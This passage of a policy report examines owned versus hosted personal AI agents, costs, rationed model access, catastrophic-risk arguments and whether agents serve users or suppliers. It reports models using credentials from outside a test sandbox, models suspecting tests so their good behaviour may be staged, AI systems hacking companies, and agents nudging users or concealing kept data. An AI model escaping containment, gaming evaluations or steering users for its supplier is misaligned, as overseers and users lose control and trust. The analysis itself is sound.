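An open monopoly would be less dangerous than a closed one, because users could keep the current version and alter it if the company turned against them. They would still depend on the company for the next version, and everyone's agent would have the same faults from training.

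### Holding the memory, the program and the data

Memory is the easiest part of an agent to own because it is mostly text. Liu and colleagues at Zhejiang University built nanoMuse as an open counterpart to Muse. On a phone, it keeps its memory in plain files that the user can open, much as OpenClaw does. On a computer, it logs each change to a memory and lets the user undo it. The user also chooses the model, from eighteen providers or their own server.

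Being able to read an agent's files does not make the agent the user's own. Liu and colleagues found that Muse's users can also open and edit its memory files, but the files are stored on Meta's computers. The files matter most when a user wants to switch to another agent. Liu and colleagues noticed that three of them have the same names in Muse and OpenClaw, so an informal standard may be forming. But they describe moving memory between agents as an aim and report no test of it.

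An agent's files are probably harder to interpret correctly than to copy. Suppose a cheap model records that a user is vegetarian because she ordered salad twice. Six months later, a stronger model treats that line as fact and books her a vegetarian dinner. Liu and colleagues want every line to record which model wrote it, when, and with what confidence, and anything the user wrote to take precedence over anything a model wrote. nanoMuse doesn't yet record the model or its confidence.

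The program is harder to hold, because an agent may rewrite parts of it. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Code Is the Body*, divide an agent into three parts:

A = (B, S, R)

B is the "body", which contains the code, prompts, tools, policies and tests that shape what the agent does. S is its private state, such as memories and passwords. R is the model, which the paper treats as a replaceable outside service. The paper calls the body "agent-owned", but a human custodian possesses it and has the final say over changes.

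If a user complains that the agent keeps booking trains with impossible connections, the agent edits a separate copy of its code, runs the tests and publishes the differences for review. The working agent stays the same until the user accepts the change, and if the new version fails its health checks, the program restores the old one. The supplier of a hosted agent can change it overnight without the user's approval.

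Zhao and Zhao's reference agent, Enoch, passed all 753 of its tests. Most of them used stand-ins for outside services, so they show that the software runs but not that the agent behaves well over months. The veto is also worth little to someone who can't read code and has no help from someone who can. The arrangement doesn't cover the model, which its supplier could replace without changing a line of the body. Zhao and Zhao have not measured how much replacing the model changes an agent's behaviour, but the change could be large because the model chooses every step.

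An agent has to share some of the user's data no matter who runs it, because a travel company, for example, needs to know something about the traveller. *Puda* (Maeda, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a data store that the user holds, which releases information at three levels of detail. A browser extension records the pages the user visits, and the store can give an outside service the list of pages with summaries, keywords from them, or only categories from a fixed list. If the user read about a winery in Yamanashi, the first level would reveal the page, the second might reveal the winery's name, and the third could reveal only a listed category such as wine.

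To test the design, eight people browsed the web in the roles of 20 fictional residents of Japan. An AI travel planner proposed trips for each character, and an AI judge scored them out of 5. Trips planned from the full browsing history averaged 4.32, and trips planned from the most detailed categories averaged 4.20, or 97.2 per cent as much. That percentage slightly overstates how well the categories did, because a basic profile with no browsing data already scored 3.30. The categories still kept about 88 per cent of the improvement from the browsing data.

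The test was less private than the design. Every level also included the profile, which gave the character's name, address and date of birth. One of OpenAI's cloud models picked the categories, so it received the detailed history. Maeda and colleagues designed the access controls but did not build them. Their main result is also slightly worrying for privacy, because if a list of categories is nearly enough to plan a holiday that somebody will like, it may be nearly enough to aim an advertisement at them.

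### What it costs

A user who is willing to rent the model can own the rest of the agent cheaply. nanoMuse needs no server if it runs on a single device. Someone with several devices can run the relay that connects them for an estimated $4–6 a month outside China, plus whatever the model company charges.

Owning a copy of the model costs much more. Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is a popular choice for home use. Its 27 billion parameters take up about 17 GB after compression. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, the model fits in 32 GB of memory if the user accepts a limit on how much text it handles at once. Agents read a lot of text, so 64 GB is more comfortable.

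HotHardware's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* gives October 2026 prices for suitable small computers. The table adds about $79 a year for each machine's electricity, assuming an average draw of 50 watts and a price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Option | Price up front | Total over five years | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 subscription | none | $1,200 | $20 |
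| $100 subscription | none | $6,000 | $100 |
| AMD-based computer, 64 GB | $2,349 | $2,743 | $46 |
| AMD-based computer, 128 GB | $3,650 | $4,044 | $67 |
| Nvidia-based computer, 64 GB | $4,999 | $5,393 | $90 |
| Nvidia-based computer, 128 GB | $6,995 | $7,389 | $123 |

The two subscriptions cost the same as Muse's paid plans. The cheapest computer in the table would take more than 14 years to pay for itself against the first plan, and just over two years against the second. These figures understate the advantage of subscribing, because the subscriber also gets a better model that someone else maintains.

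Heavy use strengthens the financial case for owning a home machine, because it has no usage caps. TechRadar's *'That is where the machine starts winning on cost'* reports on a larger workstation that cost $18,775, or $6,262 a year including electricity. It became cheaper than an expensive cloud model after 3.5 hours of full use a week. A lighter user would have spent the same $6,262 to avoid $720 in cloud charges. Most people who want an agent to handle their mail and shopping are probably closer to the lighter user.

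The hardware isn't reliably getting cheaper either. Tom's Guide's *Nvidia says 'local AI is here'* compared a $20 subscription with Nvidia's 128 GB machine when it cost $4,699. By October, a memory shortage had pushed the machine's price to $6,995. For now, saving money is a weak reason for an ordinary user to own a model, and privacy and independence are better ones.

### How far behind an owned model is

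The best open-weight models are only a few months behind the best proprietary ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the day when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Both figures may be too low, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

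Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average at four months for early 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of 6–7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a visual reasoning test about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones. Private tests are harder to train for, so the longer gap is probably the better guide to everyday use.

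None of these figures is for a model that is practical to run at home. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Compressed as tightly as Qwen, it would take up about 690 GB and need six of Nvidia's 128 GB machines, which would cost roughly $42,000 in total. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one high-end gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier, and perhaps further behind in real use. Someone who runs Qwen at home should expect a similar gap.

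How much it matters that a model is out of date depends on the job. A model from last winter can still summarize a lease or draft a letter about as well as it could then. But if the user is selling a car and the buyer's agent runs on the newest model, the user's agent may be at a disadvantage. The balance-of-power argument is largely about contests of this kind, so it supports owning the agent less than it first seems to. If AI progress speeds up, an owner who stays six months behind will also fall further behind in ability.

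### Guarding and maintaining it

An owner also has to handle their own security, which means installing updates, protecting passwords, keeping backups and deciding which added skills to trust. Meta has engineers for this, and its design is stronger in at least one respect. Muse's agent holds only stand-ins for the user's passwords, and a separate system that the agent cannot reach swaps in the real ones after approval. Liu and colleagues admit that nanoMuse has no such barrier, so anyone who compromises the device also compromises the agent.

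Defenders of ownership can reply that a break-in at one house exposes only that household, while one at a large supplier could expose millions. An owner can also divide the work among several agents. Zhao and Zhao's system can create a new agent from an old one with a fresh private state, so the agent handling somebody's job never holds the family's bank details. These answers are reasonable for a careful owner, but they don't help someone who never installs updates.

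Most people will not want to maintain an agent, and even experts find it awkward. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes running Qwen at home. The model used up its default allowance of text on mundane problems, and after he raised the limit, it spent 21 minutes drawing a pelican on a bicycle. Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* found that a top gaming card running one popular program took about half an hour to produce its first word when given a very long text.

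Setting these systems up is getting easier. Adel El Hallak, who runs AI products at Nvidia, told Tom's Guide that installing them is becoming more like installing an ordinary Windows application. Nvidia sells the hardware, but there is some evidence for his claim in a package that the AI company Perplexity now offers for Nvidia's machine. It starts every task on that machine and asks permission before sending a difficult step to the cloud. Upkeep will be harder to eliminate. If the maker of such a package installs every update automatically, the owner is trusting a supplier again, though one that holds much less of their data.

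### Sharing the machine

A non-profit or a cooperative could maintain agents for people who don't want to maintain their own. The workstation in TechRadar's report could serve eight people at once. If 26 members shared its annual cost, each would pay about $20 a month, the same as a basic subscription. Paying someone $10,000 a year to maintain it would raise that to $52. The members would get a weaker model than subscribers, but they could choose it together, and no company could withdraw it.

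They would also have to trust whoever runs the machine. nanoMuse, a non-profit project, offers a shared relay for people who don't want to run their own. The relay stores the text of a user's main conversation by default. For new accounts, the project may also keep chats with its community models to train an open model, unless the user switches this off. Liu and colleagues write that this default is the choice they are least sure of. A non-profit has less reason than an advertising company to exploit the data it stores, but its administrators can still read that data unless the system encrypts it.

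A member of a cooperative has a vote but does not own the agent outright. A vote may be enough if members can take their memory files elsewhere when they are outvoted. In that case, portability matters more than where the computer is located.

### The trainer's choices

An owned model still reflects the choices of whoever trained it. Its owner can read the agent's instructions line by line, but can't work out from the model's billions of numerical weights what it is biased towards or when it will refuse a request. If the trainer taught it to avoid a political subject or to prefer certain brands, it will keep doing so even offline.

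The owner can retrain the model, switch to another, or check its advice with a model from a different company. Lane's demand for competition therefore matters as much as his demand for openness, because a user who can choose among several trainers is less exposed to the preferences of any one of them. That choice is limited for now. By Raschka's figures, someone who wants an American model has to accept one about three months behind the leading Chinese model in ability.

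Holding a copy of the model stops the trainer from changing it after the user has come to rely on it. The owner can learn its faults and work around them, but misses any repairs until they install a new version. The same independence creates risks for other people. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

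## The case for withholding the strongest systems or not building them

Some writers don't want everyone to have a superintelligent agent, partly because some of the people who remove an open model's guardrails will mean harm. Some of these writers favor rationed access, which means building the strongest systems but giving their most dangerous capabilities only to vetted users. Others argue that nobody should build a superintelligent extension because nobody, including its user, could control it. If malicious users are the main danger, vetting lets a hospital use a system safely while keeping it from terrorists, but vetting does little good if the system itself is the danger.

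### When one person can do too much

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

Nick Bostrom imagines a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If bombs had been this easy to make, governments might have closed physics departments or confiscated glass, but the secret would have leaked or someone would have rediscovered it, and a few people would have destroyed many cities.

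His hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
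2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
3. People's motives vary widely. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few "the apocalyptic residual".

Superintelligent agents for everyone would put the first and third features under strain. An agent that could design whatever its user asked for might make several hard-to-build weapons easy to build at once. Bostrom calls his hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

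He sees restricted access as a partial remedy. It works well when a weapon needs rare materials or instruments, but fails when the ingredients are widely available. In biology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't buy their own synthesis machines. A hosted agent is like the DNA service because the supplier can refuse an order, while an open-weight model is like a privately owned synthesis machine.

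Bostrom considers surveillance for dangers that restricted access can't contain. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the feed and passes anything suspicious to an officer. He estimates that this would cost about $140 a person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He concedes that it could also help a despotic regime crush a rebellion, and he doesn't judge overall whether it should be built. Personal extensions may provide most of the equipment anyway. In its 2025 letter, Meta predicted that glasses that see and hear what their wearer sees and hears would become people's main computers. The glasses would differ from Bostrom's tag mainly in who receives the feed and whether the wearer may take them off.

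### Loyal agents and vicious owners

Kokotajlo's objection to mass distribution was that nobody may learn how to make an AI loyal. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, worries about what happens if somebody does. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. His argument has four premises:

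1. If developers solve alignment, they will probably build AGI that follows orders. This looks easier than giving a machine good values of its own, and people who run AI projects like power.
2. If progress is fairly slow, the first group to have AGI will struggle to stop others from building it. Sabotaging rival projects and then monitoring the world could fail, or could start a nuclear war.
3. If nobody stops the others, AGI spreads, and more and more people control systems that can improve themselves.
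4. Eventually someone vicious orders an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack before anyone else does. The result could be human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Two days after posting, Herd added that the first groups would probably foresee this. He now expects them to try to stop everyone else, even if the attempt is dangerous.

The first premise is close to what Meta has announced, since Zuckerberg wants each agent to share its user's goals within legal and safety limits. The third is less certain. A supplier could let agents follow almost any order except an order to start improving themselves, so the agents would spread without the ability that worries Herd. This restriction would work only while no open-weight model offered the same ability. The fourth premise depends on how much an attacker gains by striking first, which is hard to estimate for technology that doesn't exist.

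Herd asked readers to prove him wrong and found none of their suggestions workable. He thinks a handful of systems under different governments might coexist for a while, much as nine nuclear powers have, but not indefinitely. If every person had a system, there would be billions of chances for somebody to attack. He hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will grasp the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium and share the benefits. They would then work out how to give an AI good values and hand control to it, creating the single benevolent superintelligence that Zuckerberg considers impossible.

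### Who should be refused

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes spreading a technology widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restricting it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data-labelling company Scale AI at the time.

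They think AI often helps attackers more than defenders in two areas. The first is engineered disease, which can spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. The second is the software that runs power grids and waterworks, which may go unrepaired for years or decades because the operator can't switch it off or the company that wrote it has closed. A browser like Chrome is much easier to defend because it gets frequent updates. So giving everyone a superintelligent hacker, as in Zuckerberg's example, might make browsers safer but leave waterworks more exposed.

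Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips, developers to guard their models against theft, and companies to screen what customers do. The screening would include "know-your-customer" checks like those laboratories already face when ordering hazardous biological materials. A virologist who proved her identity and her need could get help with dangerous pathogens that a new anonymous account would be refused. Companies could also cut off customers who tried to bypass the safeguards. The paper proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skill of an expert virologist, because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

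Hendrycks and colleagues reject a single government project to build superintelligence, arguing that rival states would attack it. They present keeping AI from rogue actors as a temporary measure that gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Wang's move to Meta

In June 2025, about four months after the paper appeared, Zuckerberg made Wang Meta's first chief AI officer. Fortune (2025) reported that the new organization's aim was personal superintelligence. In an interview published in Chinese as Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), Wang said he and several colleagues had helped Zuckerberg write the memo setting out this aim. Observer's *Meta’s Controversial A.I. Chief Alexandr Wang Outlines His Superintelligence Playbook* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in New Delhi that the technology would be "one extension of you so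 you can be you, more."

The closest thing to an explanation of how this fits with the 2025 paper is a second-hand summary, BestHub's *Alexandr Wang on Meta*. According to the summary, Wang said that Meta kept the Muse Spark model closed because it set off safety checks on biochemistry, hacking and loss of control, and that future decisions about open models would depend on such tests. If the summary is accurate, there is little contradiction, because the paper objects to publishing dangerous weights and to serving unknown customers without safeguards, and a company can avoid both while giving billions of people a filtered agent.

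His more recent doubts about controlling superintelligence are harder to reconcile with his job. He set them out in a November 2026 essay, where he also urged the industry to leave its "default path". Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he does not say whether Meta is on that path.

### One model in two forms

Anthropic already withholds one version of a model from the general public. On 9 November 2026, it released the model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Only vetted organizations can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which lacks those safeguards.

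Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that filters on Fable block requests for high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and for most biology research. An older, weaker Claude model answers those requests instead. A woman whose agent ran on Fable could ask it to plan her week, argue with her insurer or write software. If she asked it to test her home network by trying to break in, she would probably get the older model.

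These filters also inconvenience honest users, but less than before. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with the previous version of Fable, and it says the protection is equally strong. Outside the blocked subjects, the public loses very little. Fable completed 74.6 per cent of a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 75.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

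Anthropic decides who gets Mythos. Security teams apply through one verification programme and life scientists through another, and neither is meant for ordinary people who want a better assistant. The published criteria are broad: when Anthropic was expanding Project Glasswing, its earlier scheme for defenders, it said it would prioritise essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was expanding the scheme with US government partners and that members had to meet strict security requirements.

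Some companies that haven't joined either programme can also use Mythos. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have access to it through Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and checks whether they have fixed them, but they can't ask the model for anything they like. Suppliers of personal agents could copy this arrangement. For example, an agent might use a restricted model to run a safety check on its user's home network and return only the repairs.

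By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This would conflict with the private mode that Meta has promised. Anthropic is working on a compromise in which software checks the data while it stays on the customer's own systems. If that works, a supplier could monitor the use of a dangerous capability without storing users' data.

Governments can overrule the supplier. Anthropic first split a model in this way on 9 June 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Three days later the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm without specific details of the security concern, and the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. Any personal agent that depended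 on Fable 5 would have lost its model that evening. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations after the government agreed.

### The gatekeeper's power

Whoever rations access to the strongest systems gains some of the power they deny to others, which is why Meta objects to centralizing superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes this effect among security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure and now also compete for access to models. If Anthropic gives one firm access to Mythos but not its rival, it influences which of them wins customers.

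The strength of the objection depends on what the gatekeeper withholds. Fable's users lose access to only a few subjects, so Anthropic has little power over someone who wants to run a bakery or contest a will. The objection would be much stronger if a supplier reserved its best general reasoning for approved customers. A rule that let gatekeepers restrict access only for named dangers, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would limit their power but not end it.

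Rationing also keeps tools from people who would use them for defence. Chris Boehm, a technology chief at the security company Zero Networks, argues in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that defenders can match the speed of attackers only when everyone can examine their own code. When only 200 organizations have a capability, he said, "it barely moves the needle for the industry". A small town's waterworks, for example, is a likely target but would probably not be among the first to get access. Claude Security helps with part of this problem, but only for organizations that pay for it and have staff to act on what it finds.

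### How long a restriction lasts

Access has widened quickly so far. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from letting only a handful of organizations use such a model to releasing a public version in less than three months. The public version came with filters on dangerous subjects, however, so its release is weaker evidence of leakage than the speed alone would suggest.

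The bigger problem is that Anthropic can't restrict access to competing models that others publish. If open-weight models stay 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity, an estimate listed by Epoch AI, an open-weight model should match Mythos 5.2 at finding flaws in about May or June 2027. The estimate could be wrong by months in either direction, but this kind of restriction probably won't last for years unless governments also limit open releases.

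Other developers can shorten the gap by distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic is trying to prevent unauthorized distillation of Claude, while Zuckerberg defends the practice in general. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote him on the need to protect "the principle that you can learn from anything you can observe." If people generally follow that principle, it will be hard to limit access to anything a popular model can do.

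A few months' delay can still be valuable if defenders use it. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser, but that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery rate of the previous version. Firefox had already been through several rounds, so defenders seem to need a new head start with each stronger model. Six months is plenty of time to update a browser, but very little to update a power station that runs twenty-year-old software or to install the air filters that Buterin wants in buildings.

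### If nobody can control it

Rationing relies on approved users being able to control the systems they receive. In response to Zuckerberg's essay, Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, asked what made Meta think that "they — or anyone" could control something far smarter, faster and more capable. He pointed to at least three cases of AI models, including one of Meta's, hacking other companies.

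Those incidents show that developers sometimes fail to contain systems well short of superintelligence, but not that control is impossible. Containment has improved on some tests. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate a model. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

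That is a large improvement in five months. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice a suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would get the same score as one that always behaves well, and a more capable model would presumably be better at recognizing tests.

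Hendrycks and colleagues take a position in between. They think developers can control today's individual systems reasonably well, but are far more worried about fully automated AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of a first-rate AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts such a process at full speed. On this view, an extension may be safe to give people if its capabilities stay roughly within what its developer can test, while one produced by automated research at full speed would be unsafe even in the developer's own hands.

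Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development and steer companies towards "controllable AI tools". He expects such tools to deliver scientific breakthroughs and help individuals flourish. In the car sale described at the beginning of this report, a tool could value the car, write the advertisement and compare the offers. It wouldn't hold the seller's passwords, negotiate with buyers on its own or keep working for days after she closed the app. She would spend an extra evening or two on the sale, but she would see each step before it happened.

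This path keeps some benefits of very capable AI, because tools can be superhuman within one field, but it gives up most of what makes a personal extension attractive. People want an agent because it remembers, acts and keeps working without them, so a company that added one of these features to its tool would have an advantage over competitors that didn't. A law could forbid combining these features, but it would have to define how much memory and independence turns a tool into an agent, and the agents of 2026 already have a good deal of both. A limit on capability might be easier to enforce, and would let people keep agents like Muse while ruling out much stronger ones.

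### Amplified flaws

Another objection to personal superintelligence, which predates AI agents and comes up in discussions of making people smarter, is that a person with much greater intelligence would still have the same temper, vanity and prejudices. Wang's promise that users can be themselves, but "more", is less appealing if the user is a stalker or a bully. Such a person might now abandon a plan because it takes too much work, but an agent would do that work for them.

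Herd's argument depends on there being vicious owners, because his disaster begins when one of them gives an order that better people would not give. But improving people's characters would help less than one might hope. Bostrom suggests that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive a new technology will be, and that if one person could use it to kill everyone, it would make little difference whether a thousand or five hundred people wanted to.

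Ordinary selfishness could also do great damage. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a small share of their income but devastates civilization if half the world takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of all people. Today many of them would never hear of the opportunity or act on it. Their AI agents would find it at once, and a naively loyal agent would take it. None of the users would need to be malicious, so vetting them for criminal intentions would not help.

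Greater intelligence can also correct a person's flaws. A man about to send his sister a furious message might listen if his agent suggested waiting until morning. An agent that had worked out the consequences of a small saving might warn its user about them, and agents might arrange for everyone to forgo it. Both cases require an agent that sometimes argues with its user, and many people will prefer one that doesn't. That preference is more a reason to care about how suppliers train agents than a reason to deny people agents, but the case for denying them grows stronger as the harm one determined person could do increases.

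### Agreement among states

Refusing to build superintelligence protects people only if everyone capable of building it also refuses. If Meta stopped alone, its users would move to another company's agent. If American companies stopped, users abroad would still have Chinese agents.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt between states would fail because militaries want some of the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because without reliable inspections each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence instead, in which a state seeking AI dominance would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack if possible and by bombing its data centres as a last resort. They believe this could produce a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

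The threats could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on cooperation and deterrence, warns that a project using many AIs to repair its own software might become so resistant to cyberattack that rivals could stop it only with missiles, at the risk of nuclear escalation. People who want a pause because they fear catastrophe have good reason to dislike enforcing one with such threats.

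Inspection might make a peaceful agreement more realistic. Advanced chips are physical objects that come from a small number of manufacturers, so governments can count and track them more easily than ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI inspectors could examine the work inside a data centre and report only whether it complied, without revealing trade or military secrets, though they call this speculative. They note that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation.

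Bostrom warns that international agreements can take decades, while a newly discovered danger might leave only days to respond. A pause limited to the few large data centres able to train the strongest models would be much easier to check than one that also covered models on home computers. As training gets cheaper, inspectors will have more places to visit, so states that might want a pause later have a reason to set up inspections now.

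## Does the agent serve its user or its supplier?

Most people will probably get their agents from a company, and the company will have its own interests. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) imagine a user who asks an agent to buy something for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, but pays $450 because the agent's supplier has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for within her budget, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

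An agent is loyal if it acts for its user's interests, within the law, even when its supplier or someone else wants otherwise. The agent in this example is competent and obedient, but not loyal. Such disloyalty is harder to notice than a mistake. When a real shopping bot paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, its owner could see the mistake from the receipt.

### How a supplier can shape an agent

Training probably has the deepest effect on whom the agent serves. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it on examples of good answers and then rewards the answers that people or another AI judge best. The usual criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Riedl and Desai argue that these are not enough, because an agent can meet them as developers usually understand them and still favour its supplier. If a supplier also rewarded answers that kept people using the product,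 its agent might become slightly more flattering, and nobody could trace this to a line of code.

Written instructions are easier to change. A supplier can put its own text in front of the user's message, and the model takes that text into account at every step. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Meta's instructions to Muse. Every hour, Muse updates its notes on the user and on the people in their messages, including people who don't use Muse. It records how they met, what they have in common and what they quarrel about. It also tries to infer goals the user hasn't stated and to learn which prompts work on the user. One sample note describes a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 pm. Meta did not dispute these findings.

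Whether such notes serve the user depends on what the nudges are for. Someone who keeps skipping the gym might be glad of an agent that knows when to remind them, but the same note would be useful to anyone who wanted to sell them something late at night. The agents also send lessons to Meta, such as when nudges are most persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta says it uses these lessons to improve the product.

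The instruction about forgetting is harder to defend. When a user asks Muse to forget something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this. Many chat apps keep old messages, but someone who asks an agent to forget something probably wants to know that a copy remains. Meta deserves some credit for letting users open the files that contain these instructions, but few of Muse's 4 million users are likely to look.

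A supplier can also influence which options an agent considers first. Muse can pay through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, and Meta (2026) says eligible purchases come with free cover for damaged goods and price drops. That deal seems good for users, but a similar deal with a hotel chain could put its rooms at the top of every search. A user who saw only the final recommendation would not know this had happened.

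The supplier can later change any of this for every user at once through an update, so a user who tested an agent carefully in March may know little about how it behaves in June. The supplier can also charge little until the agent has built up years of memories and then raise the fee, or give free agents too little computing power to bargain well against paid ones. Muse's users can export a copy of its files, which makes leaving easier if another agent can use them well.

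### Whose instructions win

Some developers publish the order in which their models should obey people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October 2025, has five levels of authority:

1. Root rules are fixed, and no message can override them. Most are prohibitions, such as the one on contributing to catastrophic risks.
2. System rules come from OpenAI and can vary with the product or with the user's age.
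3. Developer instructions come from a company that builds its own product on the model.
4. User instructions come from the person using the product.
5. Guidelines are defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate doesn't have to ask separately for swearing.

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-level one. Users can therefore change the guidelines and any default set at their own level, but nothing above it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks to be insulted for fun, which the model should generally do despite a default against abuse. It should not, however, help a user make a bomb.

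Suppose a travel company builds an agent on this model and tells it to recommend only partner hotels. That instruction outranks a user's request for the cheapest room in town, and the user may not know it exists. OpenAI acknowledges that developers and users can have different goals, but it gives developers this freedom because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose customers. The threat of losing customers works when users notice a restriction, such as a refusal to discuss restaurants, but much less well when they never hear about a cheaper hotel. OpenAI also rules out using its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, but a short list of hotels would be hard to call manipulation.

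In ChatGPT, OpenAI writes the root and system rules and sometimes acts as the developer too, so the supplier can control every level above the user. It also writes the next version of the rules. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz made this point about an earlier version, in which whoever controlled the top level could change the rest.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 has a similar order. Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users. But users have some protections that those businesses can't remove. A business may limit Claude to certain subjects, but may not use it to manipulate users against their own interests, and Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. In the hotel example, a user who asked about other hotels should at least learn that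 the agent won't discuss them. This is less than full loyalty, because a loyal agent would mention the cheaper room without being asked.

Zuckerberg's definition of alignment sounds more favorable to the user than either document. In its August essay, Meta promises to help each person achieve "their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. But the essay doesn't specify whose instructions take priority, so it leaves open what Muse should do when the user's goals conflict with Meta's commercial interests. Users can keep their conversations out of Meta's training data and read a record of what the agent has done, but neither control covers the instructions Meta writes.

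The published orders are more useful for judging loyalty because outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow its own document.

### Pressure from other companies

An agent can also fail its user by giving in to a shop or a website. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested this with 1,920 booking scenarios and 288 cancellation scenarios. Dylan Zongmin Liu of Stanford University released the benchmark in July 2026 and later rebuilt it from scratch, replacing all the original results.

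In each booking, one program plays the user and another plays the website. The agent holds twelve of the user's personal details, including a Social Security number and a health condition. Its standing instructions are to pick the cheapest option that meets the user's requirements, stay within budget, buy no extras the user hasn't asked for, and share only what the service needs. It must also ask before sharing two named details and report truthfully what it did. The website offers six options. One is correct, and another is bait that costs 10–25 per cent more and has the best rating.

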